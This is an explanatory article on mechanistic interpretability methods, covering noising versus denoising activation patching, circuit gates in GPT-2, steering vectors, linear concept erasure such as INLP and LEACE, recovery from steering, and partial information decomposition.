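Running activation patching in both directions can often distinguish components that can substitute for each other from components that a computation needs together. Noising copies a component's activation from a corrupted input into a run on the clean input and measures how much of the output is lost. Denoising copies the clean activation into a run on the corrupted input and measures how much of the output is restored.

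### OR gates, AND gates and sums

Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component C combines them.

Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If C is an OR gate, it outputs 1 when either A or B is 1. Noising A in the clean run doesn't change the output because B is still 1, but denoising A in the corrupted run restores the output. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both are 1. Noising A then changes the output to 0, but denoising A does nothing because B is still 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use these two gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to show that noising finds every component of the AND gate but misses the inputs to the OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse.

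If C adds A and B, patching in either direction changes the output by 1. Patching in either direction also has a full effect in a chain, where B copies A and C reads only B. A chain and an AND gate have the same negative interaction under joint ablation, but denoising A distinguishes them because it restores the output of the chain and not that of the AND gate.

The gate labels depend on which input the researcher calls clean. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs turns noising into denoising, so an OR gate becomes an AND gate. A gate label therefore describes how components produce the difference between two particular inputs, and it may not hold for others.

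### Preemption

In an OR gate, both causes are present and either would be enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a term *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) uses for causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and stops another from doing so. *Skill Path* (2024), drawing on *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that this can also happen in neural networks, where testing one cause can hide the effects of others.

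Denoising solves the problem for overdetermination but not for preemption. Suppose component A copies a signal that is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Component B copies the same signal, but only when A is 0, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. On the clean input, A is 1 and B is 0. Noising A switches B on, so the output doesn't change. Denoising A restores the output, which shows that A matters. But B is 0 on both inputs, so patching B alone has no effect in either direction. To find B, the researcher has to remove A first, as conditional co-ablation does.

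### Why noising and denoising give different scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general account of the difference between the two directions. Let Y(rest, component) be the output when the rest of the network runs on one input and the component's activation comes from a possibly different one. There are four combinations, and each needs one forward pass:

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

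denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

The paper calls the first the natural indirect effect and the second the pure indirect effect. (Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the second.) Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

This gap is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. It is 0 − 1 = −1 for an input to the OR gate, +1 for an input to the AND gate, and 0 for an input to the sum. The interaction from joint ablation has the opposite sign, +1 for the OR gate and −1 for the AND gate.

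To see where the gap comes from, suppose the later layers receive one number, z, which is the sum of the component's contribution and everything else's. Both contributions are 0 on the corrupted input. On the clean input, the component contributes m and everything else contributes b. If the later layers output 3z + 1, the noising and denoising effects are both 3m, because changing z by m has the same effect whatever value z starts from. If they output z², the noising effect is (m + b)² − b² = m² + 2mb, the denoising effect is m², and the gap is 2mb.

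In a real network, the gap likewise depends on how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later layers curve between the four runs. This is why, as shown earlier, the gap vanishes when the later layers are affine and so have no curvature. The gap also tends to be small when the two prompts are similar, because the component's output and everything else then move only a little. When the researchers moved six heads' activations gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

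The rankings show the same pattern. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the attention heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, the name-completion task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

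However, similar prompts can hide relevant heads. When the names are swapped, both prompts still repeat a name, so patching the heads that detect repetition has little effect. None of the four induction heads in the known circuit ranked in the top 26 when noising used swapped names, but one ranked second when the corrupted prompt had three different names.

### What each ranking misses on IOI

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by denoising effect and by noising effect, using the corrupted prompts with three different names. The noising ranking placed the name movers too low. Head 9 in layer 9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.58, but its noising effect was 0.29, which put it twelfth. Another name mover ranked 2nd by denoising but 142nd by noising, because noising it improved the answer. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th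 and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Nine heads detect the repeated name and pass that information on. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, the number of heads in the known circuit, but denoising ranked only one of them there. Even that one, head 5 in layer 5, had a denoising effect of 0.02, compared with a noising effect of 1.08. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring only one of these heads doesn't give the rest of the circuit enough information.

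A head with a larger denoising effect than noising effect looks like an input to an OR gate, but that doesn't make it a backup for any particular head. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Head 2 in layer 10 had a gap of only −0.07, yet it behaved like a backup, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. The gap compares a head with everything else in the network at once, so finding out which heads a given head backs up still requires joint ablation.

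Copy suppression may also explain part of the gap, because noising a name mover in the clean run weakens the suppression. In these experiments, the corrupted prompts used newly drawn names, so the right name usually didn't appear in them. The copy-suppression head would then have no earlier copy of the name to attend to, so it probably couldn't suppress it. A name mover could therefore have a much larger effect when denoised than when noised, even if no other head could replace it.

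### Two MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit

When the researchers jointly ablated each of the nine repetition heads with each of the four heads that use their output, all 36 pairs showed the negative interaction expected of a chain. They then used the sign of the interaction to test an existing account of another circuit in GPT-2 small. This circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues (2023) had described its early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1.

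Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01. They then measured how much the average logit of valid year endings fell relative to that of invalid ones. It fell by 0.374 when they ablated the MLP in layer 1, by 0.517 when they ablated the one in layer 2, and by 1.107 when they ablated both. The interaction was therefore 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216. It was also positive for layers 2 and 3, at +0.134, and negative for the other four pairs among the first four layers.

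A simple chain can't produce the positive values. The paper concludes that layer 2 overlaps in function with layers 1 and 3 and partly compensates for them. This is plausible, and the signs were the same when the researchers used values from individual prompts instead of averages. But as with the IOI heads, a positive interaction alone doesn't establish that the layers hold the same information.

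### Labelling connections as AND, OR or ADDER

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions to label the connections in a circuit. The method runs a circuit-discovery algorithm once with noising and once with denoising. Connections found only with noising are inputs to AND gates, and those found only with denoising are inputs to OR gates. Connections found in both runs are inputs to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately.

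In the first experiment, each gate consisted of two attention heads and a simple nonlinear function. With noising, the search algorithm ACDC found only one of the OR gate's two inputs. ACDC removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes, so once it had removed one input, the other became essential. A gradient-based method found neither input, because it scores each connection with all the others in place.

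The researchers then labelled connections in GPT-2 small and removed one or two at a time from the same receiving component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a clearly larger effect than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the method, which labels a connection OR only if noising has failed to find it.

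The components' known roles on IOI provide more independent evidence. Connections into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles.

Combining the two directions also gave more complete circuits. The researchers compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task. Removing a circuit found with both directions did more damage than removing one found with noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. They reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did, except with the gradient-based method, where they did much better.

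The labels depend on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of connections, because a larger noising circuit would mislabel ADDER connections as AND, and a larger denoising circuit would mislabel them as OR. But if the two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The method would then report as many AND as OR connections in any network, so the counts can't be used to tell which kind is more common.

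The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that the output requires either D alone or A and B together. Noising A has no effect because D is enough, and denoising A has no effect because B is missing, so patching A in either direction would not reveal its role.

The three gates also don't cover components whose effect reverses when other components are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all the heads outside the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so these heads help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second.

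### When several circuits explain one task

A circuit that only has to reproduce a model's behaviour needs every input to its AND and ADDER gates but just one input to each OR gate. A network with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits that all work. Two researchers could find different circuits without either making a mistake. Their circuits could also differ because they ran the network on different inputs, which it may process differently.

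Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested these explanations on a task in which the model sees a sequence of random words, then part of it again, and has to copy the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a control mixture. They ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

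Word frequency affected which connections ACDC kept. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models but small compared with the variation between samples from the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a given band.

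These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. A circuit tested on another sample from its own band was, on average, 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own sample. The researchers also added the connections found in only one band to the core found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. If the extra connections had been specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other bands.

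The tests can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different groups of components. The tests found that the circuits for the two rules in these six networks differed in structure and function.

On the copying task, however, circuits from the two rarer bands in the largest Pythia model were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The asymmetry did not appear on a subject-verb agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

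The results suggest that there is redundancy among connections, but not that the models contain several complete circuits that could replace one another. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest, so what remained could not do the task without it. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The circuits therefore seem to share most of what they need and differ in which connections supply the rest.

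OR gates would produce this pattern, but so would many small additive contributions if a circuit needed enough of them but not all. ACDC used only noising here, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Evaluation methods can also hide what a circuit is missing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes to the circuit, including connections the extraction algorithm rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only the selected connections, repeating the extraction and testing each circuit on every kind of input. If circuits from different kinds of input differ no more than repeated extractions do and work equally well on all inputs, they are probably alternatives. If each works only on its own kind of input, the network probably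 processes those inputs differently.

### When patching and ablation disagree at the same site

Researchers often test a component by patching it in one direction and then ablating it, instead of patching in both directions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and ablation measure different quantities even when the output is a simple sum. Patching changes the output by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation changes it by the size of the contribution on one input.

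Suppose two components each contribute +1 on input 1 and −0.5 on input 2, and the sign of their sum (+2 or −1) determines the answer. Copying one component's value from input 1 into the run on input 2 gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which flips the answer. Setting that component to zero in the run on input 2 leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component therefore looks sufficient under patching but unnecessary under ablation, as if the two formed an OR gate, even though their contributions simply add. Measuring the sum after patching in both directions avoids this mistake, because the sum changes by 1.5 either way.

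Khemais found a similar disagreement between patching and ablation in a small trained transformer. The network looked up values by key, and a marker showed whether it had to decode the key first. Patching the first MLP's output between the two formats recovered a median of 1.04 times the difference in the output and flipped the top answer in 85% of cases. But after the corresponding ablation, the model still answered 57% of questions in the affected format correctly. Nearly all the errors came from reading the key without decoding it, so the ablation had removed part of the right computation, but that part wasn't necessary for every answer.

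*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, a companion paper by the same author, repeated the comparison on five pairs of names in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Patching a set of six components recovered at least 96% of the difference between the two prompts for four pairs and 67% for the fifth. The gap between the patching and ablation effects ranged from 0.22 to 0.85 and was smallest for the pair with 67% recovery. The gap therefore also occurs in a pretrained model, but its size varies widely even within one task.

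### Reading the two effects together

The table applies to patching one component in both directions with the same pair of inputs and the same continuous output measure. A positive effect means the component's clean activation supports the right answer.

| Noising effect | Denoising effect | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | One of several alternatives (OR), a cause with a preempted backup, or a component that others suppress only in the clean run | Noise it together with the suspected alternatives, and check whether any component stops opposing it |
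| Large | Near zero | One of several joint requirements (AND), or a component that needs something else from the clean prompt | Denoise it together with the suspected partners |
| Large | Similar | A separate contribution (ADDER), or a link in a chain | Noise it together with the other components: damage adds up for separate contributions and falls short of the sum for a chain |
| Near zero | Near zero | Irrelevant, a preempted backup, part of a joint requirement that has an alternative, or a component with the same activation on both inputs | Ablate the main components first, or change the corrupted input |
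| Negative | Positive | A component that helps on its own but whose loss the rest of the network more than makes up for | Measure how later components respond to noising it |
| Negative | Negative | A component that opposes the right answer | Repeat after ablating the components it may be responding to |

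## Steering and erasing a concept that lies along several directions

When researchers steer a model, they add a signal and check whether a behaviour appears, which resembles denoising. Removing a direction is more like noising, since it tests whether the behaviour stops once a signal is taken away. Steering and removal can therefore give conflicting results for the same direction, just as denoising and noising can for the same component.

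### Why steering can work where removal fails

Suppose the network holds a concept along two perpendicular directions, and a signal along either is enough to produce some behaviour, as with the inputs to an OR gate. Steering along the first direction produces the behaviour, but removing that direction doesn't stop the behaviour, because the second direction holds a copy of the concept.

Steering can also work along a direction that the network hardly uses. Suppose instead that the later layers multiply the reading along the first direction by 0.01, add it to the reading along the second, and produce the behaviour when the total exceeds 0.5. Removing the first direction then changes almost nothing, but adding 100 along it produces the behaviour.

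Steering vectors are often unnaturally large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its vectors, which induce simple word tasks, were much larger than the models' natural activation changes. The study therefore compared them with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the four comparison vectors scored at most 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, but three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The Qwen results are therefore weak evidence about which direction the model normally uses for the task.

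*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests both steering and removal on a direction that makes an 80-layer model derail in its replies. Adding the direction was enough to cause derailing. To remove it, the researchers replaced the residual stream h with

h − (h · v) v,

where v is the direction scaled to length one. They did this at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write the same component back in. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23.

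The surviving cases could come from a second direction or from measurement error. The researchers estimated the direction separately for each half, and the two estimates had a cosine of 0.82. If their errors were independent and equally large, each estimate would have a cosine of about 0.91 (the square root of 0.82) with the true direction. Removing either estimate would then leave about 18% of the signal along the true direction.

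### Erasing grammatical gender

In concept erasure, researchers measure how much they must remove before a classifier can no longer find a concept. Grammatical gender is a convenient example. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) explains that the gender of an inanimate noun is mostly arbitrary, but that articles and adjectives must agree with it. Feminine nouns therefore appear near feminine word forms, and the vectors a network learns for them reflect this.

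*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which can erase gender in rounds. INLP trains a linear classifier to separate feminine from masculine nouns, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new linear classifier on what is left. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on English word vectors, using words associated with men or women instead of grammatical gender. After 35 rounds of erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions", which could easily be mistaken for dozens of copies.

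However, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) needed only one projection to do what took INLP 10 to 15. They removed the direction that joins the average of one group to the average of the other. INLP used a support vector machine, which chooses its direction mainly from the words nearest the boundary between the groups. Removing that direction can leave the group averages apart, so the next classifier can still separate the groups. INLP's extra rounds also disturbed the rest of the space. When the researchers added random projections after their single one, they got the same overall effects as INLP.

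Least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), makes the group averages equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

erased x = x − δ × [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ),

where μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the class averages, and w is the direction of the best least-squares linear predictor. LEACE measures the concept along w but subtracts it along δ. INLP measures and subtracts along its classifier's direction, and the projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues measures and subtracts along δ.

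Once the classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss can do better than one that ignores the activations. Making the averages equal requires removing at most k − 1 directions for k classes, so one is always enough for two classes. To erase part of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

The choice between w and δ also matters for finding the direction. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) compares three estimators on inanimate nouns. The difference between class averages gave better balanced results than either a support vector machine or linear discriminant analysis, which estimates w. Simple template sentences also gave better directions than natural text, where the nouns' meanings contaminated the estimate.

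### Why the number of directions is not the number of copies

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that INLP's count can change even when the information doesn't. In their two-neuron example, S is a noun's gender signal, positive for feminine nouns and negative for masculine ones, and N is an unrelated property, such as how common the noun is. S and N are independent standard normal variables.

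If the neurons hold (S, N), INLP removes the first neuron's direction and stops after one round. If they hold (S + N, N), the best classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives exactly S, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). The sum of the neurons, S + 2N, remains. Because it still contains S, a second classifier can use it to label about 65% of nouns correctly. INLP therefore needs a second round, after which nothing is left.

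The class averages differ only in the first neuron, so δ points along (1, 0). LEACE subtracts S from that neuron and leaves (N, N), which holds no information about gender. Setting the first neuron to zero would also erase gender, but it would delete the N in that neuron too, so the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

The second neuron in this code carries no information about gender on its own and helps only by cancelling the noise in the first, so it is not a copy. Two actual copies, (S, S), give the opposite result. The classifier adds them, INLP removes the direction (1, 1), and no trace of S remains after one round.

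| Neurons hold | S can be read exactly from | INLP rounds | Directions LEACE removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (S, N) | The first neuron | 1 | 1 |
| (S + N, N) | Both neurons together | 2 | 1 |
| (S, S) | Either neuron | 1 | 1 |

The discrepancy can be much larger. Jin and colleagues built a code with eight coordinates and a concept that needed exactly two directions. They then stretched and mixed the coordinates without losing information. In every mixture with substantial stretching, removing one direction at a time took eight rounds. A version that accounted for correlations between coordinates always took two.

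The count also depends on the amount of data and the stopping rule. In a related test with a two-part signal and the mixing from the table, all 20 runs went past one round with 4,000 examples, but only 15 did with 1,000. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives another case where INLP is not optimal, and describes a method that searches directly for the subspace whose removal most harms the best remaining predictor.

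### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average reading along a direction but different distributions. If masculine nouns have readings near 0 and feminine nouns have readings near +1 or −1 equally often, the averages match, but squaring the readings separates the groups. Ravfogel and colleagues found traces of this kind in their word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small nonlinear network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy. After the single projection used by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, the accuracy was 81.6%.

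Even linear scores can remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't prevent a score from ranking one group above the other. Suppose every masculine noun scores 0, three-quarters of feminine nouns score +1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, so a standard linear classifier learns nothing. But a random feminine noun scores higher than a random masculine one 75% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 would label 87.5% of nouns correctly if the groups were equally large. LEACE's guarantee applies to average loss and doesn't cover rankings or hand-chosen thresholds.

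Some erasers can even add information. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* describes a version of LEACE that uses each example's true label, and warns that it can increase the information a nonlinear classifier could extract. For example, suppose a neuron's activations are whole numbers. If the eraser subtracts 0.3 from feminine nouns and 0.1 from masculine ones to equalise the averages, the decimal part of each activation reveals the noun's gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the groups' whole distributions rather than just their averages.

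The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they may be able to use a nonlinear trace of the gender that survives erasure. They may also recompute the gender from the noun's identity. If a model still produces the right article after erasure at one layer, it may have done either, and neither requires a redundant copy at that layer. Erasing at every layer leaves fewer ways to recover the gender, but *LEACE* notes that fitting the erasers to each layer independently may not remove the concept fully. Each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so an eraser fitted to the original activations may no longer match them.

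### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

The same confusion between directions and copies arises with steering. A July 2024 experiment found more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made the small language model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in code.

The search began with one vector of length 7 that made the model reply with code when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then looked for a second vector that would produce the same activations at layer 16. After every step, the method removed any component along the first vector, which kept the two orthogonal. The experimenter repeated this search, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The layer has 2,048 dimensions, so it could hold at most 2,048 orthogonal vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Adding these vectors in the order they were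 found gave mostly code replies until somewhere in the 800s.

The new vectors were much longer than the first, with lengths of about 20. When the experimenter scaled some of them down to 7, they no longer made the model produce code.

Could one underlying direction explain all of this? Orthogonal vectors can each have a small component along the same direction d. Their squared cosines with d can't add up to more than 1, so if n vectors all have the same cosine, it is at most

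1 / √n.

For 800 vectors, that is about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of up to 0.71 along d, or 0.25 if scaled to length 7. If code appeared whenever the component exceeded 0.5, this would explain why the vectors worked at full length and failed when shortened. The original vector would need a cosine of only about 0.07 with d.

But if this explanation is right, averages of the vectors should also work. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.71 along d, so does their average, while the parts that point in different directions shrink. In the experiment, the average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, and the average of the first two produced it only sometimes.

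One reply to the report pointed out that averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length shortens the result by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The averages produced code once the experimenter scaled them back up. The vectors can therefore work together, but if their effect came only from a component along d, the scaling should not have been necessary. The need for scaling is evidence against a single direction with a simple threshold.

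A common direction could still exist for very small changes. For any smooth measure of how code-like a reply is, the effect of a tiny push depends only on its component along one direction, the gradient. A vector of length 20 may be far too large for that approximation to hold. Estimating the common direction d from the sum of the vectors, then adding d alone at a length of about 0.7, would directly test the single-direction explanation.

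Another reply looked at later layers. Layers 9 to 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. On a question about feeding a cat, most of the coding vectors produced highly similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors produced much less similar ones. This suggests that many starting directions lead to the same later state. It is better evidence than similarity on the training prompt would be, because the search had trained the vectors to match at layer 16.

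This convergence fits the results better than the idea that the model has 800 copies of a "write code" feature. The experimenter suggested that a common feature might need several directions, so that the model could use whichever interfered least with other active features, but doubted that it would need 800. A researcher could test for copies by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether these directions are active. If they are not, the vectors are artificial ways to reach a state that the model normally reaches by another route.

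The finding may not hold for other kinds of vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained three mutually orthogonal vectors to improve a model's reasoning, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. However, the study also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at most layers shifted the last layer's activations in a similar direction.

### Different vectors with similar effects

A simpler reason why a steering vector need not be unique is that some directions may have no effect on the later layers. Adding any amount of such a direction to a working vector makes no difference to the output. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove this for small changes. They also test it with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length one changed the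 trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

This test leaves the original vector in place, so it doesn't show that an orthogonal vector would work alone. Their second test replaces the vector, comparing steering with the average difference between contrasting prompts to steering with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. Similar scores are evidence for alternative directions only if both vectors move the trait well away from its unsteered level, because two vectors with very little effect would also give similar scores.

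Tracing the effect through the network gives better evidence. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared vectors obtained by three methods and added at the same layer. The vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits carrying their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. The vectors acted through largely the same later connections, so it would have been a mistake to count them as separate copies.

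### Recovery during steering

Sometimes steering works at first, but the model later returns to its task. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token. They set the strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

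In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

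The researchers then looked for autoencoder features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic replies, and found 26. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% drop, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occur without them.

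McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this recovery from self-repair such as the Hydra effect, which happens within one forward pass, before the model produces the next token. In these experiments, the first attempts averaged only 26 out of 100, so the later layers had not cancelled the steering. The recovery came many tokens later, when the off-topic text had become part of the model's input.

The beginning of a steered reply is enough to trigger a restart, even without steering. When the researchers gave these beginnings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Steering therefore made recovery harder, and the model doesn't need to detect altered activations to restart.

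Staying on topic after a recovery is harder to explain. The researchers took 447 recoveries and scored how well the model continued under steering. With no earlier text, the average score was 8.7. After an on-topic passage written without steering, and as long as the model's own correction, it was 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from changes inside the network, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

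Neither possibility requires a second copy of the concept that the steering disrupted, because the original question remains in the prompt and the model can use it again. To look for self-repair, a researcher should measure the effect of steering on the next token, before any steered text has accumulated. The kind of recovery McKenzie and colleagues describe can appear only if the reply continues.

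## Choosing a partial information decomposition

Ablation, patching and steering measure changes in a network's output, but don't directly measure whether two components hold the same information. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, addresses this by splitting the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. For example, the sources might be two neurons, and the target might be a feature such as whether a sentence is true.

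However, the standard quantities of information theory don't determine the sizes of these parts. In their 2026 review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 proposals for defining them.

### Four parts and three equations

Let X₁ and X₂ be the sources and Y the target. The first source alone carries I₁ bits about the target, the second alone carries I₂, and the two together carry I₁₂. The redundant part (Red) is available from either source, each unique part (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one, and the synergistic part (Syn) only from both together. The parts must satisfy

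I₁ = Red + Un₁

I₂ = Red + Un₂

I₁₂ = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, but once any one of the unknowns is fixed, the equations determine the other three. Most proposals therefore define the redundancy and calculate the rest.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives the co-information, which doesn't depend on that choice:

C = I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂ = Red − Syn.

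A positive C means there is more redundancy than synergy, and a negative C means the reverse. A C of zero could mean there is neither, or equal amounts of both.

If no part can be negative, the equations sometimes determine every part. When two neurons hold the same random bit and the target is that bit, I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ are all 1, so C is 1. The redundancy must be at least 1, or the synergy would be negative, and it can't exceed the 1 bit that each neuron carries. It is therefore 1, and the other parts are zero. When the target is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, one in each neuron, I₁ and I₂ are zero, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the synergy is 1.

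Every nonnegative measure agrees on these two cases. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) prove in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that such measures are guaranteed to agree only when one source carries no information about the target or adds none to what the other provides.

### The limits that the data set

An AND gate is enough to produce disagreement. If its inputs are independent random bits, each carries 0.311 bits about the output and the two together carry 0.811, so C is −0.189. The equations then allow any redundancy between 0 and 0.311 bits:

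| | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest redundancy | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Highest redundancy | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

A 0 on either input is enough to show that the output is 0, so when both inputs are 0, they seem to provide the same information. But the inputs are independent, so it is also reasonable to say that they share no information.

For any two sources, the limits are

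max(0, C) ≤ Red ≤ min(I₁, I₂).

The lower limit keeps the redundancy and synergy from being negative, and the upper limit does the same for the unique parts. Goodwell and Kumar had already noted these limits. Van Santen and colleagues call the amount by which redundancy exceeds the lower limit the overlap. Each extra bit of overlap adds one bit to the redundancy and one to the synergy, and takes one from each unique part, so a measure that gives the most redundancy also gives the most synergy.

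### How the main measures choose a value

The simplest choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets the redundancy at its upper limit:

Red = min(I₁, I₂).

It treats everything the weaker source carries as shared with the stronger one. Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, makes the same comparison separately for each value of the target:

Red = Σ p(y) × min[I(X₁; Y = y), I(X₂; Y = y)].

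Here I(X; Y = y) is the average information that X gives about the target when the target's value is y. Both measures have a well-known flaw in that they compare amounts of information but don't account for whether the information is the same. Suppose the target is a pair of independent bits and each source holds a different one. Each source carries one bit, so both measures give one bit of redundancy, even though the sources have nothing in common.

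BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, avoids this by considering other ways in which the sources could be related. It keeps each source's relationship with the target fixed, varies everything else, and takes the largest co-information that results:

Red = max C(Q), over all distributions Q with the same p(x₁, y) and p(x₂, y).

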